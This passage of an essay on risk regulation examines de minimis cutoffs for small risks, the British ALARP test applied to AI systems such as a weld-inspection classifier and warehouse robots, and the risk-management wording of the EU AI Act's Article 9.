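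Dividing a risk over time causes the same problem. A yearly risk of one in 10,000 is only about one in 3.65 million per day, so a regulator who judged each day separately would ignore it under a one-in-a-million cutoff. A company whose plant imposes a risk of two in a million might likewise apply for a separate permit for each half of the plant.

This individuation problem doesn't arise for someone who adds up expected harm, because splitting an outcome in two leaves the sum unchanged. Always using the most detailed description may not solve it for a defender of cutoffs. Smith points out that if the man distinguishes every possible quantity and mixture of dust, each outcome of drilling may be so improbable that he has to ignore them all, leaving him no basis for a decision.

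Pruss (2022) makes the same point with a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large number. The game is clearly worth playing, even though each payout is very improbable. He considers limiting the total probability that a player may ignore, but the player would still have to decide which payouts to leave out. The game looks better without the lowest payouts and worse without the highest.

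### What makes a risk negligible

In 2002 the philosopher Martin Peterson compared several definitions of a negligible risk. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, review his arguments and reject his own definition as well.

A risk is not acceptable just because it is natural. Radon is natural, for example, and nobody should ignore it. This is a problem for the proposal that a man-made risk is negligible if it is no greater than the natural risk of the same type. The proposal also cannot be applied to risks that have no natural counterpart.

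Another proposal treats a risk as negligible if scientists could never establish whether it had caused harm. Peterson answers with an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which three substances each add 0.5 percentage points to the risk of death. Among 1,000 people, each substance causes five extra deaths. If nobody would otherwise have died, investigators can identify the victims. If ten would have died anyway, investigators can detect the increase but can't tell whom the substance killed. If 100 would have died anyway, the five extra deaths can't be distinguished from random variation. The harm is the same in all three cases, so whether it matters can't depend on whether scientists can detect it.

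A fixed threshold avoids these problems, but Peterson calls it arbitrary because there is no clear reason to ignore a lifetime risk of 1 in a million and not one of 1.00001 in a million. This is a fairly weak objection to a regulation, since speed limits are arbitrary in the same way and drivers still need them.

Peterson preferred a vague limit. Nobody can say exactly where it lies, but some risks are clearly below it, such as a lifetime risk of one in a trillion. Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that whether a risk can be ignored depends on how many people face it. A one-in-a-trillion risk would kill 100 million people in an imaginary population of 10²⁰, while a risk of one in 10,000 would probably kill nobody in a population of 100. They conclude that any plausible cutoff must depend on context, and that their arguments apply equally to cutoffs based on expected harm rather than probability.

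But it is unclear which context the regulator should use. Suppose the 10 million people in the opening example live in 10,000 towns of 1,000 people. In each town, one of the hazards kills someone about once in 1,000 years, and the council can reasonably call that negligible. Across the country, the same hazard kills about ten people a year, so councils that decide separately will ignore deaths that are practically certain. A national regulator would count those deaths, but it should also consider the people the hazard will affect in future and the other chemicals that companies will introduce, which nobody can predict. If the regulator may choose either level, it can classify the same risk as negligible or not.

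Having to predict the future is a particular problem for cutoffs, although every method of regulation involves some guesswork. In an ordinary cost-benefit comparison, preventing ten deaths is worth about the same however many other hazards exist, so the regulator can judge one hazard without knowing the total.

Lundgren and Stefánsson have another objection to rules that ignore small risks completely. Suppose two playground paints cost the same and differ only in that one slightly raises the risk of cancer in children with a very rare condition. A rule that ignores this risk ranks the paints as equal, but the safer paint is better if such a child comes to play and no worse otherwise. Using the ignored risk as a tiebreaker would settle this case, but not one in which the safer paint cost a penny more. Kosonen (2022) shows in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that tiebreakers can still lead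 someone to choose an option that is worse in some circumstances and better in none.

### Adler's search for a justification

The legal scholar Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, asks whether any major moral theory supports a cutoff. He starts with theories that judge a policy by its expected consequences. If *P* is the probability of some harm:

value of policy = *P* × (value if the harm occurs) + (1 − *P*) × (value if it does not)

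As *P* gets smaller, the harm counts for less, but it never suddenly stops counting.

Theories based on rights seem a more promising basis for a cutoff, because a very small risk might not wrong anyone. Adler's counterexample is a person who, for a thrill, exposes you to a bomb with a one in 10 million chance of exploding. If it explodes and kills you, that person has surely wronged you. Yet most of us think it permissible to drive to work, even though driving may impose a larger risk on pedestrians. Adler thinks driving is permissible because of its benefits, so a rights-based theory should compare risks with benefits and doesn't need a cutoff.

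He gives the example of a factory process that kills ten people a year and saves $70 million compared with a cleaner one. At $6 million per death, the harm is $60 million. Respect for people's rights plausibly requires the benefit to be several times the harm, so the process is wrong. If the risk were a hundred times smaller and the saving stayed the same, the saving would be about 117 times the harm, and the process might be permissible. But if the saving also fell to $700,000, the process would be as wrong as before, even though the risk to each person would be very small. The British disproportion factor similarly gives extra weight to safety. Under both methods, a small risk can be acceptable because reducing it would cost a lot, but not just because it is small.

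### The mysterious stranger

The best argument for ignoring some probabilities comes from cases where maximizing expected value leads to absurd choices. In Smith's version, a stranger threatens to order a nuclear strike that will kill billions of people unless you give him your wallet. You don't believe him, but you can't rule out that he is telling the truth. If the chance that he is telling the truth is one in a billion and the strike would kill five billion people, refusing leads to five deaths in expectation. You should then hand over the wallet to maximize expected value, and if you still hesitate, he can threaten something worse. If you ignore probabilities this small, you can refuse and keep the wallet.

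This is a serious problem for Parfit's view of single chances, but it does much less to justify a regulator's cutoff of one in a million per person. The stranger's threat will almost certainly harm nobody, whereas each hazard in the opening example will almost certainly kill someone. Kosonen describes a man who fires a gun into the air at a celebration. Everyone in the crowd enjoys a few seconds of excitement, and each person has only a negligible chance of being hit, but the falling bullet will probably hit someone. If we ignored each person's risk separately, we would have to call the shot good for everybody.

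Even a cutoff for the chance that anyone is harmed has problems. Kosonen finds that the more plausible versions can lead a person to accept a series of trades that guarantees a loss. Smith describes a lottery in which an innocent person dies if someone draws the one marked ticket. With enough tickets, the lottery is less likely to kill someone than a drive to the pharmacy is, but most people would accept the drive and refuse the lottery.

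Smith therefore suggests ignoring outcomes that are abnormal enough, meaning that they would need a special explanation. A fatal crash on a short drive would need one, such as failed brakes, but drawing the marked ticket wouldn't. This also solves the asbestos problem, because finding asbestos of either kind is no more abnormal than finding the less abnormal kind.

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, reply that abnormal harms can be common and cheap to prevent, and can also be the most serious. An extreme level of radon, for example, is more abnormal than an ordinary level and more dangerous. This seems decisive against using Smith's test in industrial safety. The collision at Clapham Junction needed a special explanation, and a railway that ignored such collisions would ignore many of the accidents its safety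 rules are meant to prevent.

### Limiting what the cutoff exempts

Several repairs keep a numerical cutoff but restrict what it can exempt. The most direct one applies the cutoff to the hazards' combined risk. If the 1,000 hazards together may add no more than one in a million to anyone's yearly risk, they kill about ten people a year rather than 10,000. This answers the accumulation objection for the hazards that the regulator adds up. But the regulator can't add up everything, because everyday risks alone far exceed one in a million. It has to choose a category, such as food additives or all chemicals, so the individuation problem returns. It also has to decide who may use the allowance, much as Pruss's player had to choose which payouts to ignore. If it grants exemptions in the order people apply, a useless dye might use up the allowance before useful medical packaging is considered.

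In *An Analysis of the de minimis Strategy for Risk Management*, Mumpower (1986) expects cutoffs to be beneficial or harmless in most cases, but warns that the nominal and actual levels of risk can differ greatly. In the opening example, the nominal level is one in a million and the actual level is one in 1,000.

A cap on the number of exempt sources is easier to administer. If ten sources are exempt and each adds a risk of death of at most one in a million a year, nobody's added risk exceeds one in 100,000 a year. That still allows about 100 deaths a year among 10 million people, and the cap gives companies a reason to register two hazards as one source. A hazard with a risk of one in a billion would also take up one exemption, the same as a hazard a thousand times larger.

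The regulator could instead lower the cutoff when more people face the risk, as the NRC's abandoned policy did for widespread practices. Suppose it tolerates one expected death per century from each hazard:

cutoff = 0.01 deaths per year ÷ number of people affected

| People affected | Yearly risk ignored |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10 million | 1 in 1 billion |

This largely answers Parfit's objection about large numbers. But it needs a separate limit on individual risk, because otherwise ten people could each face a one in 1,000 chance of death every year. *De Minimis Considerations in Health Risk Assessment* likewise holds that regulators must consider both individual and population risk. Together, 1,000 of these hazards would still cause about ten deaths a year. The towns also remain a problem, because if every council counts only its own 1,000 residents,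 each can ignore a risk of one in 100,000, and the same product could kill 100 people a year across the country.

Under all of these revisions, a council that may ignore the cancer risk still has no reason to buy the safer paint for the playground, even when that paint costs nothing extra.

### A cutoff for attention

That objection doesn't apply if the regulator uses the cutoff only to decide where to focus. Britain uses its broadly acceptable level this way, so a company whose risk falls below it would still have a duty to choose the safer paint.

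The duty also solves much of the accumulation problem. Eliminating one of the 1,000 hazards would prevent about ten deaths a year, worth £22.6 million at HSE's current value for preventing a death. Even with a disproportion factor of 1, the company must spend up to that amount each year if an effective measure exists, whether or not it knows about the other 999 hazards. Dividing the hazard into parts doesn't change this unless the disproportion factor falls as the risk gets smaller, as it does in some British practice. A company might then use a lower factor for each part than for the whole.

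But companies may neglect a duty that nobody checks, and the 10,000 deaths could then continue unnoticed. If every hazard costs too much to prevent, the deaths will continue even when every company complies. The regulator therefore still has to estimate the total from time to time and decide whether it is tolerable.

Individual risk is also a poor guide to where inspectors can save the most lives. A hazard that gives 10 million people a yearly risk of 0.9 in a million kills nine of them a year, while one that gives 100 workers a yearly risk of one in 10,000 kills one per century. An inspector who looks only at risks above one in a million will miss the hazard that kills 900 times as many people. The workers have a good claim to protection because each faces a larger risk, but this doesn't justify ignoring the other hazard.

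Adler regards saving time and effort as the most promising defence of cutoffs. Nobody can analyse every possible outcome, and a quick screening test may be worth its occasional mistakes. But it is hard to know which test to use, because finding out whether a test gives good enough answers would mean comparing it with the full analysis the regulator wanted to avoid. Adler knows of no accepted theory that solves this problem. Regulators can partly get round it by fully analysing a random sample of the hazards they have screened out, to estimate how many deaths the cutoff is missing.

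## Applying the ALARP test to a single AI system

British employers already have to apply the ALARP test to AI in their workplaces. HSE expects them to assess any use of AI that affects health and safety and to reduce the risk so far as is reasonably practicable, including the risk from cyber attacks. For nuclear sites, the consultancy Adelard says in a report for ONR, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), that the benefits of using AI must outweigh the risks it adds and that the remaining risk must be ALARP. After seven months of workshops with industry on AI that analyses images, ONR (2026) concluded that Britain's outcome-focused rules suit the technology, although this is not its formal position. A company still needs a way to calculate the risk of a particular system.

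### The risk of relying on a model

Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?*, propose a method. Several of them work at HSE or the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research. They define model risk as the expected harm from a model's incorrect or misused outputs. For each situation the model may meet, and each output it may give there, they multiply three numbers and then add up the results:

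chance of the situation × chance of that output × impact

Benefits count as negative impacts. The impact comes from what people do with the output, so a bad model that nobody uses has no risk beyond the cost of developing it. Engineers make the same calculation for their existing method, which also has some risk, and choose the method with the lowest total risk. They therefore compare the AI with current practice rather than with perfect safety.

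In the worked example, Di Francesco and colleagues trained a classifier on X-ray images of welds to recognise sound welds and three defects: cracks, gas pockets (porosity) and "lack of penetration", where the weld metal does not fill the joint. The company can pay an inspector £350 per image, rely entirely on the classifier, or use a hybrid method in which the inspector checks only the images where the classifier predicts a crack or lack of penetration. Repairs cost between £500 and £3,000. On the paper's assumptions, leaving a lack of penetration unrepaired costs about £97,500 on average, while a missed crack costs half as much and missed porosity costs a tenth as much.

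| True state of the weld | Inspector | Classifier alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | £350 | £93 | £44 |
| Cracking | £1,350 | £3,156 | £3,441 |
| Porosity | £850 | £2,424 | £2,283 |
| Lack of penetration | £3,350 | £4,502 | £4,825 |

The inspector is the cheapest option for every kind of defect, because the classifier sometimes passes a bad weld as sound. But most welds may well be sound, and inspecting each of those still costs the company £350. If the three defects are equally common, the hybrid is cheaper overall than the inspector once about 84.5 percent of welds are sound. At 95 percent, the hybrid costs about £217 per weld and the inspector £425.

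### What the weld result depends on

The classifier did not miss any of the 60 welds with lack of penetration in the test. The higher cost in that row comes almost entirely from a statistical assumption, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary weld for each possible answer, including one that the classifier wrongly passes:

1/64 × £97,500 = about £1,520 per weld

If the classifier made no misses or other errors, it would cost £3,000 for these welds, less than the inspector. The assumption is still reasonable, because a classifier that missed 3 percent of such welds would have about a 16 percent chance of passing a test of 60 without a miss.

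The paper also assumes that the inspector never makes a mistake, which is admittedly unrealistic but sets the hardest standard for the classifier to meet. The result is quite sensitive to this assumption. If the inspector misses more than about 1.2 percent of welds with lack of penetration, or about 3.8 percent of welds with cracks, using the classifier alone becomes cheaper for that defect. The magazine Operations Engineer reports that human inspections of nuclear plant structures detect about 90 percent of defects. Those inspections are of a different kind, but the figure makes a perfect inspector a poor assumption for a real decision.

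The case for keeping the inspector also depends on how much failures cost. In the example, a major failure costs £240,000 on average, about a tenth of the value HSE places on preventing one death. If each major failure killed someone, the expected cost of missing a lack-of-penetration defect would be roughly £660,000, and the case for keeping the inspector would be much stronger.

Di Francesco and colleagues treat model risk as ALARP once further testing would cost more than it is worth. They estimate that perfect knowledge of the classifier's reliability would be worth at most £5,107 for 100 images that show lack of penetration. For sound welds it would be worth nothing, because no plausible result would change the choice of method. This is a useful way to decide where to test, but it is cost-benefit analysis without the extra weight British law gives to safety. An employer would also have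 to consider other ways to reduce the risk, such as having an inspector check a sample of the welds the classifier passes.

### A sensor for a robot fleet

Suppose that a fleet of warehouse robots gives each of 50 workers a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. A sensor costing £20,000 a year would halve the risk. At £2 million per death prevented, it is worth:

50 × 0.0001 × 0.5 × £2,000,000 = £5,000 a year

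The sensor therefore costs four times its benefit, and whether the company must buy it depends on the rule:

| Rule | Most the company must spend per year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cost-benefit analysis | £5,000 | No sensor |
| Disproportion factor of 3 | £15,000 | No sensor |
| Disproportion factor of 10 | £50,000 | Sensor |
| Zero risk | No limit | The robots stop |

The zero-risk rule stops the robots even with the sensor, because a risk of 1 in 20,000 remains. The rule leaves out the risk of the alternative, such as moving the loads with forklifts, which is the same mistake the designers made when they scored inaction as harmless.

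HSE's usual starting point is a factor of up to 3 for workers, so the company can probably refuse the sensor. If the 50 people were members of the public, the same risk would be at the tolerability limit for the public, so HSE's factor of 10 for high public risks would apply and the company would have to buy the sensor. The 61508 Association's *ALARP Framework* (2019), guidance for the process industries, recommends a factor of 5 and a value of £2.2 million per death. By that standard the company must spend up to £27,500, so it would have to buy the sensor even for workers.

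With a factor of 3, fairly small changes in the assumptions can reverse the answer. If the sensor also prevented £6,000 of damage a year, the net cost would fall to £14,000, or 2.8 times the benefit. A risk of 1 in 7,500, a third higher than the estimate, would also require the sensor. HSE therefore recommends varying the assumptions, particularly when a company uses the calculation to argue against a measure. It does not accept such a calculation as the only argument. The company also can't refuse the sensor on these figures if similar warehouses already fit it as accepted good practice.

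### ALARP as an objective function

An engineer could build the same rule into a planning program or a learning agent. The version below is an illustration, not a published standard. The program considers only options that keep each person's yearly risk at or below the tolerability limit, and among those it chooses the one with the lowest total of:

cost + (disproportion factor × value of preventing a fatality × expected deaths)

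The robots cause 0.005 expected deaths a year without the sensor and 0.0025 with it. With a factor of 3, the total is £30,000 without the sensor and £35,000 with it, so the program leaves the sensor out. With a factor of 10, the totals are £100,000 and £70,000, so the program includes it. Under a limit of 1 in 1,000, the program could not choose a faster setting with a risk of 1 in 500, however much income that setting would bring in.

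The hard limit works like an absolute priority, but risk below it can be traded against other benefits at a finite rate. To represent British law properly, the engineer would also have to exclude options that fall short of relevant good practice. The limit should apply to a worker's total risk at work, so the robots can account for only part of the allowed risk.

HSE expects the disproportion factor to rise with the risk, which makes the penalty convex: each extra unit of risk costs more than the one before. Suppose the factor rises in a straight line from 1 at zero risk to 10 at the workers' limit. If *r* is a worker's yearly risk, *L* the limit and *V* the value of preventing a fatality:

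factor at risk *r* = 1 + 9*r*/*L*

penalty per worker = *V* × (*r* + 4.5*r*²/*L*)

The penalty is the area under the factor's line, multiplied by *V*. With *V* at £2 million and *L* at 1 in 1,000, the program would pay up to £8,375 a year to reduce each of the 50 workers' risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. If the workers' risk started at the limit, the program would pay up to £48,875 a year for the same absolute reduction. Both reductions prevent 0.0025 expected deaths a year, but only a company near the limit would have to buy the £20,000 sensor.

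An engineer could easily make the mistake of multiplying the whole risk by the factor for that level of risk. The penalty would then rise too steeply, and near the limit the program would give up 19 times what the benefit is worth instead of 10 times.

A convex penalty also discourages a company from concentrating risk on a few workers. If one worker faces a 2 in 10,000 risk of death and another faces none, the penalty is higher than if each faces 1 in 10,000, although the expected deaths are the same. This seems fair, but the penalty may favor an option with slightly more total deaths because it spreads the risk more evenly.

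### A cap without a price

Designers of learning agents often limit risk with a constrained Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent repeatedly chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state and action. The constrained version adds a running total of harm:

maximise expected reward, subject to expected harm ≤ cap

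The harm can be an accident. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) assigns a cost of 1 to a run that reaches an error state, such as a collision, and 0 to any other run, so the expected cost is the probability of reaching an error state.

Suppose the cap is 1 in 1,000 per worker. The robots already meet it at 1 in 10,000, so the agent has no reason to add the sensor that would halve the risk, even if it costs £1. The agent would also speed up the robots for an extra £1 of earnings, as long as the risk stayed below the cap. If that raised each worker's risk to 9 in 10,000, it would add 0.04 expected deaths a year, valued at £80,000 before any disproportion factor.

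A cap on harm and ALARP differ in how the penalty for harm is set. A common way to enforce a cap is to penalize the agent for each unit of harm and adjust the penalty until the agent just meets the cap. If the agent would meet the cap without a penalty, the penalty falls to zero. Under ALARP, someone sets the penalty beforehand, and it stays above zero. This is why *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that ALARP may keep companies reducing risk. An engineer can combine the two by keeping the cap and subtracting a fixed penalty per unit of harm from the agent's reward.

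A cap on expected harm also doesn't distinguish frequent small losses from a rare disaster. *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead caps the probability that the agent's total return falls below a chosen minimum. This controls bad outcomes more directly, but it still doesn't reward the agent for reducing that probability below the cap. An agent can also satisfy a cap by doing nothing useful, so *Practical Risk Measures in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports both how often the agent completes its task and how often it breaks the constraint.

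*A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025) adopts Koopman and Widen's view that safety for autonomous systems means satisfying a set of constraints rather than optimising risk. Reducing risk sufficiently is typically one constraint, and others can cover legal and ethical issues. Having these separate constraints is a good reason not to put a monetary value on everything. But someone still has to decide how much risk reduction is sufficient, and ALARP is one way to do so.

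### Rare events, new conditions and attackers

All these calculations need a probability of harm, and for a single AI system that number may be little better than a guess. If the estimate for the robots is right, the fleet will kill someone about once in 200 years. Ten years without a death would be weak evidence for that estimate, because even if the true risk were ten times higher, the chance of no deaths in ten years would be about 61 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that the risk is no higher than estimated, the company would need about 600 years without a death.

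Engineers therefore rely on simulations and searches for dangerous situations. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) recommends ALARP as the rule for when to stop searching, since nobody can find every situation in which a car's design is inadequate. Car makers have a standard for judging the risk from hardware and software faults, but a car can also hit someone when nothing has broken, for instance because its camera software doesn't recognise a person in an unusual pose. The review concluded that estimating this second kind of risk still needed research, so engineers could not yet say reliably when further searching had become too expensive for what it found.

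An estimate can also become outdated. The weld classifier's test results may not apply to a different steel or a new X-ray machine. World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector* reports advice from an earlier trial that a company moving an AI system to a new operation should assume its existing training data is no longer adequate. Adelard thinks it is probably infeasible in most cases to assure a system that keeps learning during use, because the company would have to show that every possible change in the system's behaviour is safe.

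Identical robots may also fail together. Suppose a faulty update has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of making the fleet kill five of the 50 workers. Each worker's risk is still 1 in 10,000 and the expected deaths are still 0.005 a year, but the five deaths would happen together. The new sensor may not help if it uses the same image-recognition software as the robots, because it could overlook the same people. Adelard warns that training several versions of the software on slightly different data has unpredictable effects and won't remove mistakes in the shared requirements.

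Tests on ordinary images don't measure the risk of deliberate attack, because an attacker looks for images that fool the classifier. Di Francesco and colleagues changed the pixels of an X-ray that showed lack of penetration until their classifier classified the weld as sound. They did this to understand how the classifier works, but a contractor could use a similar method to hide bad welds. If someone altered one in every 100 images of such welds, the expected cost would rise by about £930 per weld, even though the classifier had passed its tests.

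Johnson, Gheraibia and Kelly (2020), in *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)*, note that an attacker can make the true risk substantially higher than an ALARP estimate, and that security concerns can make the estimate itself more uncertain. Engineers expect a safety case to stay valid until the system or its use changes significantly, but someone may discover a new vulnerability at any time. A company might therefore have to reconsider whether its risk is ALARP even though it has changed nothing.

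### Stating confidence as well as risk

Johnson and colleagues write that regulators often ask a company to justify how confident it is in its risk estimate. They draw the estimate with a range around it and point out that the top of the range may be in the unacceptable region.

In a report for the British government's defence laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) show how to include such doubts in a safety case. They attach a level of confidence to each claim, such as the confidence from a statistical test. They then look for "defeaters", reasons why the claim might be false or inadequately supported. For instance, the engineers may have missed a hazard or tested too few situations. The engineers either answer each defeater with more evidence or reduce their confidence in the claim. In practice this is often a matter of judgment, and Bloomfield and colleagues regard the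 mathematics of combining doubts as a research topic.

Even a small doubt can change the decision about the sensor. Suppose the company is 95 percent confident that each worker's risk is 1 in 10,000, but thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a wrong assumption has hidden a risk of 1 in 500. The average is then:

(0.95 × 0.0001) + (0.05 × 0.002) = 0.000195, or about 1 in 5,100

If the sensor would halve the risk in either case, its benefit rises from £5,000 to £9,750 a year. With a disproportion factor of 3, the company must now spend up to £29,250, so it has to buy the sensor. The company might object that the factor already allows for this doubt. With a factor of 1, it would have to spend only up to £9,750 and could still refuse to buy the sensor.

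The average risk is well below the tolerability limit for workers of 1 in 1,000, but there is a 5 percent chance that the true risk is twice the limit. A regulator who wants to enforce the limit therefore has to specify how confident a company must be that the risk is below it. If the regulator requires 99 percent confidence, the company must find better evidence or make the robots safer, whether or not its cost-benefit calculation justifies the sensor.

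## European product law and the AI Act: reducing risk "as far as possible"

European Union product law often sounds stricter than ALARP because it requires manufacturers to reduce risk "as far as possible". The European Commission has argued that cost should not limit this duty. In 2007 it lost a similar argument about British employers in Case C-127/05, but in 2010 it objected to ALARP in the main safety standard for medical devices. The first draft of the EU's AI Act took its wording on risk reduction from the medical-device rules.

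### ALARP in the medical-device standard

Medical device makers manage risk by following ISO 14971, an international standard. They list a device's hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, reduce the risks that are too high, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In Europe, a company that follows an approved ("harmonised") standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

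In November 2010 the Commission objected that ISO 14971 did not match the EU's directives on medical devices. CEN, a European standards body, kept the standard's requirements unchanged but revised the annexes in the European edition that compare the standard with EU law. CEN's *Medical devices* (2012) lists seven points on which the standard differed, or seemed to differ, from EU law.

The standard allowed manufacturers to discard negligible risks, for example, but the directives required them to reduce every risk, however small, and to weigh all the risks together against the device's benefit. The standard also let manufacturers choose their own level of acceptable risk, but under the directives they could not stop reducing a risk just because it had reached that level. The standard's guidance described ALARP, whereas the directives required reduction "as far as possible" with no "room for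 economic considerations". Even if a safer design had made a risk acceptable, the manufacturer had to add protective measures and warnings, unless these would not improve safety.

Suppose a better seal would add £1,000 to the cost of each of 10,000 implants and prevent an expected 0.1 deaths in total. At HSE's current value for preventing a death, the benefit is £226,400, so the £10 million cost is about 44 times the benefit. A company could refuse the seal under ALARP, even with a disproportion factor of 10, but the 2012 annexes required the manufacturer to fit it.

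Notified bodies, the organisations that certify medical devices for the European market, thought this left manufacturers with no clear point at which to stop reducing risk. The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014), which the Commission had not accepted, cited the preamble of the main directive. The preamble says that "reducing" risk should be interpreted in the light of "technical and economical considerations" compatible with a high level of protection. This is a good argument because the passage deals with the kind of phrase in dispute.

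The group also suggested when a manufacturer could stop reducing a risk. It could accept the risk if death or serious harm was unlikely. Otherwise it could stop when it met a recognised standard for that kind of device or, if none existed, the state of the art. The group added that manufacturers must not trade safety against business interests. But cost probably still affects these stopping points indirectly, since the experts who write a standard for insulin pumps are unlikely to require a part that no hospital could afford. *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) reports that some consultants told manufacturers to keep their cost comparisons in a separate document.

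### Benefit in place of cost

The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation kept the phrase "as far as possible" but defined it. A manufacturer must reduce risks as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit–risk ratio". Fraser and Bello y Villarino give the example of an electrosurgical unit. Lowering its power would make it less dangerous, but below a certain power it no longer works, so the manufacturer doesn't have to lower it that far.

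The definition does not mention money, and the £1,000 seal makes the implant safer and no less effective, so the manufacturer apparently still has to fit it. BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* (2019) likewise told manufacturers that the old directives and the new regulations all required them to reduce risk as far as possible.

Cost could still matter indirectly. Suppose the higher price meant that 100 of the 10,000 patients went without the implant, and that the implant saves the life of one patient in 50. Two people would die for lack of an implant, while the seal would prevent 0.1 deaths. ISO's guidance says that a safety measure can make a device too expensive and therefore unavailable. But it is unclear whether patients who never receive a device count in its benefit–risk ratio.

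The ratio can't be a simple division, either. Suppose software that reads scans finds 500 tumours a year that doctors would have missed, and leads to 20 unnecessary operations. If the manufacturer made it skip the hardest scans, it might find 350 tumours and lead to 7 unnecessary operations. Benefits divided by harms would rise from 25 to 50, but patients would lose 150 diagnoses to avoid 13 unnecessary operations. The definition makes sense only if manufacturers compare the total benefit with the total harm.

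### The wording of Article 9

Article 9 of the AI Act requires companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems to manage their risks. High-risk systems include those for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, lending, education and policing, and those in regulated products, such as medical devices. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*, legislators have postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the amendment left the risk-management duties for the listed uses unchanged.

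The wording did change before the Act passed:

| | Commission's draft, 2021 | Parliament's amendments, 2023 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing risk through design | "as far as possible" | "as far as technically feasible" | "in as far as technically feasible" |
| Remaining risk | "judged acceptable" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "judged to be acceptable" |
| Weighing measures against the system's benefits | No | Yes | No |

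The final text, which the European Commission's *Article 9* reproduces as it stood in July 2026, covers known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but only those the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The provider must eliminate or reduce these risks as far as technically feasible through "adequate design and development", and add other controls "where appropriate" for risks it can't eliminate. The remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must also be acceptable.

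A system can meet one requirement without meeting the other. For example, a face-recognition system might be as accurate as engineers can make it and still make too many mistakes for police to rely on. In such a case, the acceptability test works like a tolerability limit, although nobody has specified where that limit lies.

Article 9 doesn't specify who judges the remaining risk. In practice the provider judges it first, because the provider runs the risk-management process and, for most of the listed uses, certifies its own compliance. Notified bodies will check some regulated products. National authorities can challenge the provider's judgment once the system is on the market, and courts can review the authorities' decisions.

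Article 9 also contains no test of what is acceptable. It requires the provider to test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", much as Lord Justice Asquith required mine owners to weigh risk against cost before an accident. Setting thresholds in advance makes it harder for the provider to relax them after seeing the results, but the provider can still choose lenient ones at the start. It can also choose a convenient metric, since a hiring tool may look fair by one measure and unfair by another.

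### Whether cost may count

Read literally, Article 9 makes cost irrelevant, because an expensive measure is still technically feasible. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 2 percent of 50,000 applicants a year, and retraining it would reduce this to 1.9 percent at a cost of €3 million a year. On this reading, Article 9 requires the retraining, which would spare 50 people a year at €60,000 each.

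Fraser and Bello y Villarino criticised the 2021 draft for this kind of result. They argued that a provider can always add one more measure, so a duty that ignores cost gives it no principled reason to stop. Companies will then point to the "state of the art", which may mean little more than what large technology companies already do. When Fraser and Bello y Villarino wrote, Google had just said that it would "recalibrate" how much AI risk it would accept, to keep up with OpenAI. If industry practice defines the duty, such competition can weaken it.

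Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred a test of reasonableness, as in negligence law. A provider would consider how likely and how severe the harm is, what the precaution costs, and how much less useful it would make the system. The obvious objection is that the provider would be weighing other people's rights against its own money, and they admitted that a strict phrase like "as far as possible" may discourage selfish cost-cutting. In response, they proposed giving safety extra weight, involving the people affected, and having regulators guide the judgment. They suggested ALARP as a compromise, partly because its bias towards safety can grow with the risk, which suits a technology with a small chance of very serious harm.

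They thought "as far as technically feasible" was workable only if other references to reasonableness qualified it. The final text kept that phrase but dropped two of Parliament's qualifiers, the word "reasonably" before "judged" and the comparison with benefits. It kept some others, such as the requirement that measures be "appropriate and targeted".

Scholars disagree about the result. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* interprets the Act through ALARP, so that a provider could stop reducing risk once further reduction would be grossly disproportionate. Other lawyers would let it stop as soon as the next measure costs more than it is worth. They argue that the legislators deliberately dropped "as far as possible" and that supporting innovation is one of the Act's stated aims. Whether a system's greater usefulness can justify a larger risk is a separate question,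 and Ebers argues in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that under the Act it generally cannot. An AI system in a pleasure boat and one in a medical device would then face the same test, although society has much more to gain from the second.

Plain cost-benefit analysis seems the least convincing of these readings, because it would give safety less weight than British law does even though the European wording sounds stricter. Providers have a stronger case for considering cost when they choose additional controls, which Article 9 requires only "where appropriate". A provider that refuses a feasible design change because of its price is taking a legal risk.

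Considering cost wouldn't settle the hiring example anyway. To apply ALARP, the provider would need a monetary value for preventing a wrongful rejection, and there is no official figure comparable to the value of preventing a fatality (VPF). If the value were €10,000, the retraining would cost six times its benefit, and whether ALARP required it would depend on the disproportion factor.

### A standard that leaves the level open

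A harmonised standard could fill some of these gaps. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have drafted one for this purpose, *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026). They sent it out for comment in May 2026, and the German consultation closed on 11 November, according to DIN, Germany's standards body. A companion standard on quality management seems to be further ahead, since StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* lists it without the "pr" that marks a draft.

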